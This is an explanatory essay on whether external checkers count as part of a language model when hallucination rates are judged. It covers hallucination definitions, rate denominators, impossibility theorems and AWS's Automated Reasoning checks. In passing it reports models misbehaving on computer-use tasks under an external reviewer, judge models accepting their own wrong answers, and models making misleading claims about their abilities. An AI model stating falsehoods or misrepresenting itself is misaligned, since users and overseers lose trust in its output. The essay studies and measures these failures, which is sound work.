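# Should a language model's external checkers count as part of the model when its hallucination rate is judged?

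## What is counted when an AI is said to hallucinate

A language model is a network, trained on a large body of text, that writes new text in reply to a prompt. Some of what it writes is fluent and plausible but false, and such statements are usually called hallucinations. Developers can train the network to make fewer of them, or they can leave it unchanged and add a checker that catches false statements before they reach the user, such as a proof checker, a search engine, a set of rules or a human reviewer. Some developers who add a checker call the result "hallucination-free", and critics reply that the language model still hallucinates as often as before.

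A test in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), a paper from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, illustrates the disagreement. In May 2025 the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source language model, for the birthday of one of them, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong. If a program checked each date the model wrote against a trusted register and blocked any that was missing, the model would still write "3 July", but the user would read "I don't know".

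Whether a hallucination occurred depends on whether errors are counted in the model's draft or in the message shown to the user. The model made the same error in its draft as it had without the checking program, but the user read nothing false.

### The language model and the checked system

The *language model* is the trained network alone, without tools. A *checker* is anything outside the language model that passes, blocks or corrects its output. The *checked system* consists of the language model, the checker and the rule that decides what reaches the user. The *draft error rate* is the share of the language model's outputs that are wrong before checking, and the *released error rate* is the share of answers reaching the user that are wrong.

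In the birthday case, the draft error rate is 100%. The released error rate is undefined because the checked system released no answers. Its *coverage*, the share of questions that get an answer, is zero. Checkers also make mistakes, letting wrong outputs through (a *false pass*) or blocking right ones (a *false rejection*). These mistakes, along with any retries after a block, determine how much error is left.

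Developers can publish results both with and without an external checker. The launch page for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, does this for a safety benchmark on computer-use tasks, where the checker is AutoReview, an external reviewer that can refuse a model's actions. The older GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved in 22.0% of cases without the reviewer and 4.3% with it, while Astra misbehaved in 2.4% and 1.8%. The benchmark measures conduct, not false statements, but hallucination rates could be reported the same way. The results also show that a checker can hide much of the difference between models. Sol's rate was about nine times Astra's without the reviewer, but only a little over twice Astra's with it.

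### What the checker compares the output with

*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) divides methods of detecting hallucinations into those that compare the output with a trusted reference and those that use no reference, for instance by testing whether a model's answers are consistent with each other. It is useful to divide checkers further into formal rules, documents, models and people, because these fail in different ways.

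A formal rule gives a definite answer on whatever it covers. In the forum post *100% Hallucination Free LLM*, a developer describes a code generator whose checker confirms that every function in the generated code exists. If one doesn't, the language model tries again up to two more times, and if the check still fails, the system returns an error. The post isn't evidence of how well this works, and the developer acknowledges that the code can still do the wrong thing, such as fetching rows from the wrong database. The post is also inconsistent about whether the language model hallucinates. Its title says the model is hallucination free, but the third step begins with the words "If the LLM hallucinates".

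Documents are a looser standard. A checker that uses them tests groundedness, meaning whether the cited or supplied source supports the statement, and it has to interpret both the source and the statement. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) reports an audit of 606 flags raised by an automated verifier. Of these, 284 were true hallucinations and 235 were the verifier's errors; the rest came from disagreements between sources or from mismatched versions. If every flag had blocked an answer, nearly two in five blocks would have been the checker's mistake. Most of the confirmed hallucinations were near misses, such as a wrong numeric threshold or a recommendation at the wrong strength, rather than complete fabrications.

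A second model can also act as judge. *Verification Mirage* (2026) had six models judge answers to questions about medical images, without identifying which model had written each answer. After adjusting for differences in how lenient the judges were, all six were more likely to accept a wrong answer of their own than one from another model. A developer who uses the same model to write and check answers should therefore expect the checker to miss some of the writer's errors.

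In *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, Hintsanen (2026) built a gate that scores each draft on three signals: whether repeated answers agree, whether a rephrased question gets the same reply, and how many of the answer's words occur in the supplied text. On 50 test items, three older OpenAI models answered when they should have abstained in 30% to 50% of cases. The gate alone cut this to between 18% and 24%. It did badly when two supplied sources conflicted, because a model would pick one side and repeat it consistently. For two of the models, it let through 70% of those items. Adding an instruction to abstain lowered the overall rate to between 0% and 4%, but the instruction alone lowered it to between 0% and 6%. Most of that improvement therefore came from the language model following its prompt rather than from the gate.

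Last, a person can compare the output with anything, within the limits of their knowledge and patience. Axios' *Why AI is still making things up* (2025) advised users to "keep a human somewhere in the loop".

### Contradicting the source, the training data or the world

Counting errors also requires a definition of error, and researchers have used several. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace the term to machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source text. Researchers studying summarization then applied it to any passage the source did not support, even a true one. As language models began answering open questions with no source text, many researchers came to use the word for factual error. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) describes the same change and warns that the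 choice of definition affects what a benchmark measures.

The senses of "hallucination" can conflict over a single answer. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), a supplied text gives 2001 as the year Google was founded, and the model answers 1998. The answer is correct but contradicts the text, so it is a hallucination for someone who wants a faithful summary but not for someone who wants to know when Google was founded.

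In *HalluLens*, a set of hallucination tests, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) distinguish hallucination more sharply from factuality. Factuality is correctness about the world, which must be judged against an outside authority. Hallucination is inconsistency with what the model had access to. It is *intrinsic* when the output conflicts with the input and *extrinsic* when the output is inconsistent with the training data. If a model repeats a popular falsehood from its training data, it makes a factual error but does not hallucinate. Bang and colleagues add that refusing when uncertain reduces hallucination without improving factual knowledge, whereas supplying extra documents can improve it. The distinction is hard to apply to commercial models, because outsiders cannot inspect their training data. *HalluLens* therefore draws its questions from Wikipedia, on the assumption that most advanced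 models have trained on it.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), the company's summary of the paper with the birthday test, uses the everyday sense of hallucinations, "plausible but false statements generated by language models". By that definition, the blocked "3 July" is a hallucination, since the language model generated it. Liu and colleagues define hallucination as inaccurate modelling of the world that is "observable to the user". Their phrase seems meant to separate a model's output from its internal state, not to deal with checkers, but taken literally it excludes the blocked answer, which the user never sees.

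Liu and colleagues also ask anyone who reports a hallucination rate to state what counts as the truth, how much of it the model could see, and which source prevails when sources conflict. That is a sensible minimum. People also keep using "hallucination" in new ways. For example, OpenAI's Astra page has a test for "capability-hallucination", meaning a model's misleading claims about its own abilities.

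### The same answers, several rates

Even when the boundary of the model and the definition of hallucination are fixed, the rate depends on the denominator. If a language model gets 100 questions, answers 60 correctly and 25 incorrectly, and declines 15, its wrong answers are 25% of all questions, 29.4% of the 85 it answered, and 62.5% of the 40 it didn't answer correctly.

Each of these is in real use. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) calls wrong answers over all questions the hallucination rate, and reports wrong answers over answers given as a separate figure. Bang and colleagues use the per-answer version, under the name "hallucination rate, when not refused". The remaining denominator comes from Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, a test of 6,000 factual questions that models take closed-book, that is, without search, documents or other tools. With *i* for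 incorrect answers, *p* for partially correct ones and *a* for abstentions, their formula is:

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The formula leaves out correct answers, so it measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it lacks the right one, rather than its overall error rate. A model with 95 right answers and 5 wrong ones scores 100%, because it never declined to answer when it lacked the right answer. A model with no right answers, 10 wrong ones and 90 refusals scores 10%. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the October 2026 edition, keeps the formula. *MedMemoryBench* (2026), a test of memory in health-care assistants, also divides by incorrect responses alone and counts refusals as incorrect.

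Published results show how much hangs on this. OpenAI gives the split of right, wrong and declined answers for two of its older models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Dividing the wrong answers in each of the three ways gives:

| Wrong answers as a share of | Invented model (60 right, 25 wrong, 15 declined) | gpt-5-thinking-mini (22, 26, 52) | o4-mini (24, 75, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
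| all questions | 25% | 26% | 75% |
| answers given | 29.4% | 54.2% | 75.8% |
| questions not answered correctly | 62.5% | 33.3% | 98.7% |

The invented model and gpt-5-thinking-mini score the same on the top row, but the invented model looks far better on the middle row and far worse on the bottom row. o4-mini does worst on every row, even though it gave slightly more right answers than gpt-5-thinking-mini, because it almost never declined to answer. *KGHaluBench* (2026) found the same effect in two models that each answered 38.8% of questions correctly. One hallucinated on 30.0% of questions and the other on 58.7%, because the first abstained more often.

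A checker also changes these numbers by turning wrong answers into refusals. Suppose one blocks 20 of the invented model's 25 wrong answers and none of the right ones. The user now gets 65 answers, 5 of them wrong. The rate falls from 25% to 5% per question, from 29.4% to 7.7% per answer, and from 62.5% to 12.5% by the AA-Omniscience formula. The language model has not changed, and the number of right answers is still 60. Rates before and after checking are comparable only if they use the same formula, because a draft rate per question and a released rate per answer have different denominators.

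Long answers can contain many claims, so an evaluator must also choose whether to count hallucinated claims or answers that contain at least one. Das and colleagues tested systems that fetch legal texts and pass them to a language model. GPT-5, with a keyword search over the European Union's data-protection law, made 17.9 claims per answer on average. Of its claims, 1.5% were hallucinated, and 20.1% of its answers contained at least one hallucinated claim. These figures are roughly consistent, since about 24% of answers of that length would contain one if errors occurred independently at that rate. Das and colleagues also give a stricter count, which includes only claims the reference contradicts and leaves out those it merely fails to support. By that count, the rates for the same answers are 0.9% of claims and 10.7% of answers. An accurate report of GPT-5's hallucination rate in this test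 could therefore give a figure as low as 0.9% or as high as 20.1%.

The number of claims per answer also affects how models compare. Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight model with a different search method, hallucinated 4.7% of its claims, three times GPT-5's share. But it made only 6.0 claims per answer, and 21.5% of its answers were faulty, nearly the same share as GPT-5's. *HalluHard* (2026) notes that a model can raise its claim-level accuracy by making fewer and less informative claims. Refusals also affect some rates. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026), which counts invented names of software packages, a refusal lowers the rate per response but is not counted in the rate per name, and one model refused 31.5% of the time.

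Without these details, a published rate is nearly impossible to interpret. OpenAI's Astra page lists 4.2% on an "internal hallucination benchmark". In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) used archived copies of the page to trace the figure from 4.2% to 2% within hours and back to 4.2% the next day. OpenAI attributed the changes to fixes meant to give its best estimate of the available model's performance. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Forlini that the accompanying technical document omitted even the number of test items.

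### The dispute

The case for judging the whole system starts with the user, who cannot be misled by a false draft that is never released. OpenAI says hallucinations are not inevitable, because language models can abstain, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* counts a model that always answers "I don't know" as making no errors. If a model gets credit for abstaining on its own, it is arbitrary to withhold that credit when an external checker produces the same reply. Systems are also already blamed for false statements. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), for example, traces all four fabrication incidents in one deployed agent to stale or faulty text that the surrounding software had fed to the model. It may therefore be fair to credit systems when they prevent false statements.

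The argument against counting the checker as part of the model is that the language model still writes false statements as often as it did without the checker. Those statements reach the user again if the checker is removed, or if a question falls outside the checker's rules and documents. Calling such a model "hallucination-free" credits the language model with the checker's work. It also replaces the question people had been asking, whether the language model itself can avoid asserting falsehoods, with the easier question of whether something else stopped them before they reached the user.

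## A question database and a calculator: the "model" that never errs

Some computer scientists and journalists have concluded that language models will always hallucinate. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by Adam Tauman Kalai, Ofir Nachum, Santosh Vempala and Edwin Zhang, offers a counterexample. It says a "non-hallucinating model could be easily created" from a question-answer database and a calculator. The model would answer a fixed set of questions, such as the chemical symbol for gold, and well-formed sums, such as 3+8, and reply "I don't know" to everything else.

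This device is not a language model in the usual sense, because it contains no trained network. It also has no draft error rate, since nothing in it writes drafts. The four researchers can call it a model because their mathematics treats a language model as any probability distribution over text, whatever produces the text. That definition covers a lookup table, and it also covers a trained network with a checker attached, if one takes the distribution of the messages the combined system releases. The theory therefore doesn't settle which components count as part of the model.

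### The lower bound

The counterexample belongs to an argument that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. A base model is a network fresh from pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text from a large corpus. Later stages, known as post-training, turn it into an assistant. The argument rests on a lower bound for the base model's error rate. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version of the paper that appeared in Nature, keep it as their first theorem:

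err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The symbols have these meanings:

- V is the set of plausible texts that are valid, and E the set of plausible texts that contain an error, here a falsehood. |V| and |E| are the numbers of texts in each. "I don't know" belongs to V.
- err is the probability that the model writes a text from E.
- err_iiv is the model's error rate on a yes/no test, "is it valid?". Half the test items come from the training distribution, which the theorem assumes to be free of errors, and half are random picks from E. The model "accepts" a text if it gives that text a probability above 1/|E|.
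- δ measures miscalibration. Take all the texts that the model accepts. δ is the gap between the total probability the model gives them and their total probability in the training distribution.

Kalai and colleagues argue that writing true statements is at least as hard as recognising them. Their proof splits texts by whether the model gives them a probability above 1/|E|. A false text above this threshold is a mistake on the yes/no test. It makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model writes it with a probability of more than 1/|E|, so it adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv. Below the threshold, the mistakes are true texts to which the model gives too low a probability. If these make up a certain share of the training distribution, a calibrated model must put about the same share of its own probability below the threshold. The true texts there can account for at most |V|/|E|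 of that probability, because each one gets 1/|E| or less, so the rest goes to false texts.

Pretraining pushes δ towards zero. It minimises a loss that grows when the model gives low probability to text that occurs. If the model gave the accepted texts too much or too little probability in total, scaling them all down or up would lower the loss, and δ is the slope of the loss under that scaling. A δ of zero is a weak condition, because a model that gives every text the same probability meets it even though its probabilities carry no information. OpenAI's plots for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions show good calibration before reinforcement learning and worse calibration after it.

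In its more familiar sense, "calibrated" means that a model's confidence in an answer matches its chance of being right. OpenAI's web summary, also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, uses the word this way when it suggests that it can be easier for a small model than a large one to know its limits. This kind of calibration helps a model abstain, unlike a small δ, which forces it to err.

### Birthdays that appear once

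The best-known consequence is for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a base model should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthday facts.

Facts that a model has seen only once matter because they indicate how many facts it has never seen. This doesn't mean that models fail on the facts they have seen once, which they could memorise. The estimate goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of the observations in a sample are of things that turned up only once, roughly a fifth of future observations will be of something new. A model can only guess a birthday it has never seen, with one chance in 365 of being right.

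The full theorem holds with a probability of at least 99% and has correction terms:

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here sr is the share of training examples whose question appears only once with an answer, N is the number of training examples, and |E| is 364, the number of wrong dates for each person. With sr at 20%, δ at zero and 100 million examples, the bound is 18.0%. With one million examples it is 7.7%, so "about 20%" applies only to very large training sets. Country capitals appear so often that sr is close to zero and the bound requires few or no errors, which is consistent with how rarely models get them wrong.

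Kalai and colleagues also show that a calibrated learner can get close to this limit, erring at most 20.1% of the time with 100 million examples. According to the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, this learner memorises every birthday it has seen and picks a random date for the others. It abstains on each question as often as the training text does, whether or not it has the answer. Adding more "I don't know"s to an error-free corpus would therefore not stop a base model from hallucinating, because the model would copy how often the phrase appears without learning when to use it.

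### What abstaining does to the bound

A hypothetical case shows why the database can avoid errors. Suppose people ask only for birthdays, the training text always gives a date, and two systems have both stored the right answers to 80% of the questions. For the other 20%, one system guesses a random date and the other says "I don't know".

| | Guesses | Says "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| err_iiv | 10% | 10% |
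| δ | 0% | 20% |
| Lower bound on err | 19.5% | below zero |
| Actual err | 19.9% | 0% |
| Coverage | 100% | 80% |

Both systems store the same birthdays and do equally well on the yes/no test. The second assigns a fifth of its probability to a reply that never occurs in the training text, which makes δ large enough to cancel the bound.

The theorem holds for both systems but constrains only the calibrated one. "Inevitable only for base models" is a loose summary of this. Even a base model could avoid errors by always writing "I don't know" or by copying training documents at random, but it would predict text poorly, and pretraining selects for good prediction.

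A checker like the one in the earlier birthday example, with a complete register, would leave the guessing system's draft error rate at 19.9%, as the theorem requires. The released error rate would be zero, with coverage just over 80%. The theorem supports the critics' claim that the language model errs as often as before, if errors are counted in the drafts. It is also consistent with the developer's claim of no errors, which concerns only the released messages.

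### The version in Nature

The Nature version, published on 22 April 2026, keeps the bound and the 20% example but drops the database and calculator, along with the statement that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. Kalai and colleagues still hold the position behind them, but in milder words. They describe hallucination as a product of training objectives and evaluation incentives "rather than an inherent LLM deficiency". They add that models "should be poorly calibrated" after alignment, the training meant to make them behave as intended, because aligned models should not hallucinate. The table above shows the same reasoning, that a system that never errs has to depart from the distribution of its training text.

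The new version does mention a database, but in a different role. Models often invent references to books and articles. The birthday theorem cannot explain these errors, because most publications appear many times in the training data. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks may represent such facts poorly, and remark that a database of titles would be more reliable.

The new version also has an experiment on abstention in real models. On the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA, each of four models wrote two answers, and the same model then judged whether they agreed. If they did, the system released the first answer. If not, it abstained. The published scores imply these shares of all questions:

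| Model | Right, without check | Right, with check | Wrong, without check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers for three of the models and a third for Claude Opus 4.5. It also lowered the share of right answers by 3 to 13 points, and no model came near zero errors. All four are now some way behind the most capable models, but the check gives up some right answers to avoid wrong ones, as the database does to an extreme degree.

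*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025), a rebuttal to OpenAI, denies that a language model can make this trade properly by itself. It argues that "I don't know" corresponds to nothing inside the network. Rare patterns and missing information both produce weak signals, it says, and abstention is a learned phrase that the model produces in contexts like those where the phrase appeared in its training. That seems too strong, since *Why Language Models Hallucinate* cites earlier research in which a network's internal activations helped to predict whether its answers were right. In the Nature experiment, too, the models abstained more as the stated reward for abstaining rose, with one exception.

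The models still did not abstain enough. When Kalai and colleagues told them that a wrong answer would in effect lose three points and a right one gain one, all four scored below zero without the consistency check, so a program that always replied "I don't know" would have beaten them. Under the ordinary instructions and without the check, Gemini 3 Pro would do worse than that program once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeded about 2.5 times the reward for a right one. With the check, that threshold is nearly 7 times the reward.

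Changing only the instructions can also greatly change the error rate. Under the ordinary instructions, GPT-5-mini got 16.0% of the questions right and 20.8% wrong, and declined the rest. When told that only correct answers earned credit, it got 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong, and declined 1.5%. The network therefore has no single draft error rate, and critics who say that a language model "still errs as often" when a checker is added are comparing drafts written under one particular prompt.

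### A theorem about every computable model

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) makes the best-known argument for inevitability and is one of the works the database was meant to answer. It defines a language model even more broadly than Kalai and colleagues do, as any computable function that takes a text and always returns a text. A "formal world" is a function f that gives the one correct output for each input. A model hallucinates with respect to f if, no matter how many examples of f it has trained on, its output differs from f's on at least one input.

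The proof uses diagonalisation, a method Georg Cantor devised to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. Xu and colleagues list all the models, in all their stages of training, as the rows of a table, and all possible inputs as the columns. They then define f along the diagonal, so that its output for the first input differs from the first model's, its output for the second input differs from the second model's, and so on. The resulting f is computable, and every model on the list gets at least one input wrong. They extend this to infinitely many errors per model by making f differ on each input from all the models listed so far. Applied to a single model, the construction shows that any computable model hallucinates in some world.

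The proof's weak point is that "some world" is defined after the model is fixed, so as to contradict it. For the database and calculator, which never change, that is a world in which 3+8 is not 11 and the symbol for gold is not Au. Failing in that world doesn't count against the device in ours. Xu and colleagues argue that the result carries over because their formal world is part of the real one, but the result is only that no model is right in every possible world, and a user only needs a model to be right in this one.

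Xu and colleagues do name real tasks that are out of reach. Listing every string of length n over two letters takes about 2^n steps, which is more than a model with a polynomial time limit has for large n. No program can decide, for every pair of statements in first-order logic, whether one follows from the other. A system can still decline such questions, but the paper is inconsistent about whether declining counts as hallucination. Under the formal definition, "I don't know" is an error whenever the ground-truth function f gives a different answer, so it counts the same as an invented date. In their discussion, however, Xu and colleagues write that a model may refuse any number of questions and that a model that never answers never hallucinates. The database therefore hallucinates nearly all the time under the formal definition, but under the discussion's account it does so only in worlds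 where its entries or its arithmetic are false.

### Whether a checker escapes the theorem

Adding a computable checker does not by itself avoid the theorem, because a program that runs a language model, runs the checker on its output and then prints either the answer or "I don't know" is also a computable function from text to text. If the checker might run forever, a time limit ensures that the program finishes. Xu and colleagues make the same point about ensembles of models, which they treat as one large model.

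Yet they also call their theorem "inapplicable" to models that use search engines, calculators or databases, because these supply information about the truth by a route other than training examples. That is only partly right, because a calculator or a frozen database is just more program, and the proof applies equally to the larger program. The theorem doesn't apply to a system whose answers change when the facts change, because it consults a live source, a measuring instrument or a person who can go and look. The proof's diagonal construction needs the system's answers to stay fixed while the facts are varied. So the theorem still covers a model with an external checker, unless the checker has this kind of access to the facts.

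Even when the facts don't change, a system that is never wrong must abstain on some questions that have definite answers, as an old construction in computability theory shows. Suppose a system takes questions of the form "does this program print yes or no?" and always replies "yes", "no" or "I don't know". Someone can write a program that runs the system on this question about itself and then prints the opposite of the reply, or "yes" if the system abstains. Any "yes" or "no" from the system is then wrong, so it can avoid error only by abstaining, even though the correct answer is then "yes". Adding a checker does not change this, because someone can write the same kind of program for the combined system.

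*Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) argues that the substantive question is therefore coverage, meaning how large a class of questions a system can be guaranteed to answer correctly if it must never hallucinate.

### Infinitely many errors that almost never occur

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the theorem and prove a slightly stronger one, but deny that it explains any practical failure. Infinitely many errors can still be a negligible share of the answers users see. Suppose people ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time and so on. A system that fails on every question from number 21 onwards fails on infinitely many questions, but users see a failure only about once in a million questions.

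The proof uses a program called the Rote Memorizer, which is close to the database without the calculator. It stores every question and answer in its training data, returns the stored answer if a question is repeated, and otherwise returns an empty text. An empty text counts as a hallucination unless it is an acceptable answer. The error rate still shrinks towards zero as the number of correct training examples grows, provided they come from the same distribution as the users' questions.

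The program needs an impractical amount of data. For an alphabet of 27 characters and questions of up to 20 characters, the leading factor in the formula is 27^21, or about 10^30 examples. Suzuki and colleagues do not recommend using the program, but they show that no method can do much better in the worst case without some assumption about how the truth is structured. Real language models do better because much of language has patterns, though patternless facts such as birthdays remain hard. The paper's results are compatible with the birthday theorem because, as training data come to cover everything that users ask, the share of facts seen only once falls to zero, and the theorem's lower bound falls with it.

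Suzuki and colleagues concede that whether a rare error is negligible depends on the use. Their guarantee is also an average over the expected mix of questions, so it gives little assurance to someone whose questions are unusual.

### Learning to detect hallucinations

To do better than a stored list, a checker may have to learn what is true. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) study this as a game in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*. An adversary picks one world from a list of possible worlds, each a set of true statements, and shows the detector that world's statements one at a time, eventually including every one. The detector can also ask whether the language model would produce a given statement. After each step, the detector guesses whether the model ever produces a falsehood, and it succeeds if its guesses are all correct from some point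 on.

They prove that a detector can succeed exactly when it could also work out, from true statements alone, which world it is in. The computer scientist Dana Angluin characterised in 1980 when that is possible, and few collections of worlds qualify. A simple case shows the difficulty. Let every numbered statement be true in one world, and let only the first n be true in each of the others, with a different n for each. A model that produces all the statements hallucinates in every world except the first. A detector that has seen statements 1 to 50 cannot tell whether number 51 is false or has just not come up yet. (The illustration in the paper, where the true statements are the multiples of an unknown number, is mistaken. The greatest common divisor of the numbers shown eventually equals the unknown number, so a detector does exist. The theorem is unaffected.)

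If the detector also sees false statements labelled as false, detection becomes possible for every countable collection of worlds, though with no limit on how long it takes. Karbasi and colleagues see this as theoretical support for training on human feedback.

Their impossibility result applies to checkers that learn only from true text and judge the model as a whole. It does not rule out a checker with a register of birthdays, which judges one date at a time and does not have to learn the truth. However, such a checker can only verify birthdays that are in the register.

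### How much the counterexample proves

The database and calculator refute the claim that every question-answering system must sometimes state falsehoods. To defend that claim, someone would have to name a falsehood that this system will state, and the diagonal argument can produce one only by changing the facts.

The device is a poor guide to useful systems. Its calculator can handle infinitely many sums, but sums and stored questions are a tiny share of what people ask a chatbot. The infinitely many failures in Suzuki and colleagues' argument are likewise a tiny share of use. Other theoretical work suggests that the narrowness is hard to avoid. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan showed, in a game like the one above, that a generator can always reach a point after which it produces only new and true statements. But *Why Language Models Hallucinate* reviews research finding that, for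 broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. The database is an extreme case of the second.

The example also ignores much of the practical work. The system's designers must decide in advance which questions it accepts and in what form. "What is the chemical symbol for gold?" matches an entry, but "what do chemists write for gold?" may not. If a language model does the matching, it can pick the wrong entry, and the system will then give a false answer even though the database contains no errors. Someone must also update entries that can change, such as the name of a prime minister.

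Above all, the device can determine with certainty whether it has an answer, while a language model has only a degree of confidence. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) simulates a model that gets 25% of its answers wrong and is well calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the answers it holds with 80% confidence are right. Because many wrong answers still have the same confidence as right ones, the model has to discard 52% of its right answers to cut its error rate to 5% by abstaining. Out of 100 questions, the user then gets 36 right answers instead of 75. A checker that blocked every wrong answer and nothing else would keep all 75.

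## Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks: how much error a checker removes

Real checkers sort answers less cleanly than that. One well-documented example is Automated Reasoning checks, which Amazon's cloud-computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), sells to companies that run chatbots. AWS released the product in August 2025 with a post titled *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025).

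Amazon's wording of the claim has varied. In a notice from the same month, *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), AWS promises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses from LLMs". It used nearly the same words in June 2026, in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026). In All Things Distributed's *A chat with Byron Cook on automated reasoning* (2026), Cook, an Amazon computer scientist, says the product can "verify accuracy by up to 99%". In AWS's own tests, the checker recognised about 15 of every 100 correct answers, though a reader could take "accuracy at detecting correct responses" to mean that it recognises 99.

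### From policy document to verdict

A customer uploads a policy document, such as a lender's mortgage rules. Software splits the text into passages, and a language model translates each passage's statements into variables and logical rules. In AWS's mortgage example, one rule is that a loan with a down payment below 20% of the price is not a conventional mortgage. The software then merges variables that mean the same thing and removes duplicate rules. The customer can inspect the rules, run test questions and correct mistakes.

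The second stage runs whenever the chatbot answers a question. Suppose it has told a customer that $30,000 down on a $350,000 house qualifies for a conventional mortgage. Language models translate the exchange into the policy's variables, with the two amounts as premises and the mortgage type as the conclusion. They do this three times, and by default a claim can receive a verdict only if all three translations support it. A solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical statements can all be true at once, then compares the claim with the rules. In this example, it calculates a down payment of 8.57% and finds that the conclusion must be false.

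The solver can return four verdicts:

- *Valid*: given the rules and the premises, the conclusion must be true.
- *Invalid*: the conclusion must be false.
- *Satisfiable*: the conclusion could be true or false, depending on something the answer leaves out.
- *Impossible*: the premises themselves contradict the rules.

If the translations disagree, or the text is too complex or doesn't fit the policy's variables, the customer instead gets a message identifying the problem.

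*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025), AWS's paper on the product, gives an example of what an exact solver adds. A chatbot tells a senior with $35.40 that this is not enough to visit a park in the low season. The visit costs $35.75 with the senior discount and tax, but the park also sells admission credits at 60 cents per dollar. A senior who buys $15 worth of credits pays $35.34 in total, even though using them reduces the discount. The solver found this combination and returned "satisfiable". Two language models acting as judges, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, accepted the chatbot's answer.

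The mathematical guarantee covers only the solver's step. *Position* (2026), a paper on combining neural networks with formal logic, argues that a system keeps its guarantee if a language model translates and a sound solver makes the decision, whereas a learned judge can offer only probabilities. That guarantee applies to the translated claim rather than the English one users read. If all three translations contain the same mistake, or the rules omit something, the solver's proof can be valid even though the English claim is wrong. In its documentation, *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, AWS gives the example of a student who claims extra time for homework because of a fake doctor's note. The checks may find the claim valid if the policy has no variable for whether the note is genuine.

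The product also returns only a verdict, and the customer's own software decides whether to show, rewrite or withhold the answer. AWS therefore sells only part of a checked system, and the error rate among released answers depends partly on how each customer uses the verdicts. The figures below assume that a customer releases only answers marked valid.

### What the 99% measures

AWS's announcements do not define the 99%. In *Prove It, Part 2*, an article for start-ups, AWS links the figure to the use of language models for translation and cites the paper for its method. The paper's headline measure is "soundness", which Bayless and colleagues define as

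soundness = 1 − (false passes / all decisions)

They set themselves a target of at least 99%. An, Bayless and colleagues report newer results in a revised version under the same title. They began with ConditionalQA, a set of questions about policy documents with human-annotated answers, and altered some of the answers by removing a condition, reversing the claim or merging contradictory statements. This gave them 377 valid answers and 186 that were not valid. They ran each one three times, with rules that no human had corrected:

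| | Valid answers | Answers that were not valid |
|---|---|---|
| Checker confirmed | 169 | 10 |
| Checker did not confirm | 962 | 548 |

The checker passed 10 wrong answers in 1,689 decisions, so its soundness was 99.4%. But it confirmed only 179 answers in total, so 5.6% of the answers it confirmed were wrong. It left 962 of the 1,131 correct answers (85%) unconfirmed. Its accuracy, the share of all verdicts that were right, was 42.4%. Approving every answer would have scored 67%. The 2025 version of the paper has similar results, with 13 false passes among 176 approvals and 884 of 1,047 correct answers unconfirmed.

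An and colleagues defend soundness as the measure their customers need. A company with thousands of conversations a day wants to know how likely any one request is to get a wrong approval, which was about 6 in 1,000 in this test. Someone reading an answer marked valid wants to know how often such answers are wrong, which was 56 in 1,000. The researchers acknowledge that their measure "rewards abstention", because a checker that never approved anything would have perfect soundness. They therefore also report the share of correct answers confirmed, while AWS's announcements give only the 99% figure.

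*Prove It, Part 2* confuses the two measures. In it, AWS writes that more than 99% of the answers marked valid on this dataset really were valid. According to the paper, the share was 94.4%, or 92.6% in the earlier version.

Soundness also distorts comparisons between checkers. These figures come from the counts that An and colleagues give for several methods on the same 1,689 decisions:

| Checker | Soundness | Approved answers that were wrong | Answers approved | Correct answers approved |
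|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, three translations | 99.4% | 5.6% | 10.6% | 14.9% |
| AWS, one translation | 98.4% | 7.8% | 20.4% | 28.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, with extended thinking | 97.1% | 7.3% | 39.7% | 55.0% |
| LINC, another logic-based system | 99.9% | 1.3% | 4.5% | 6.6% |

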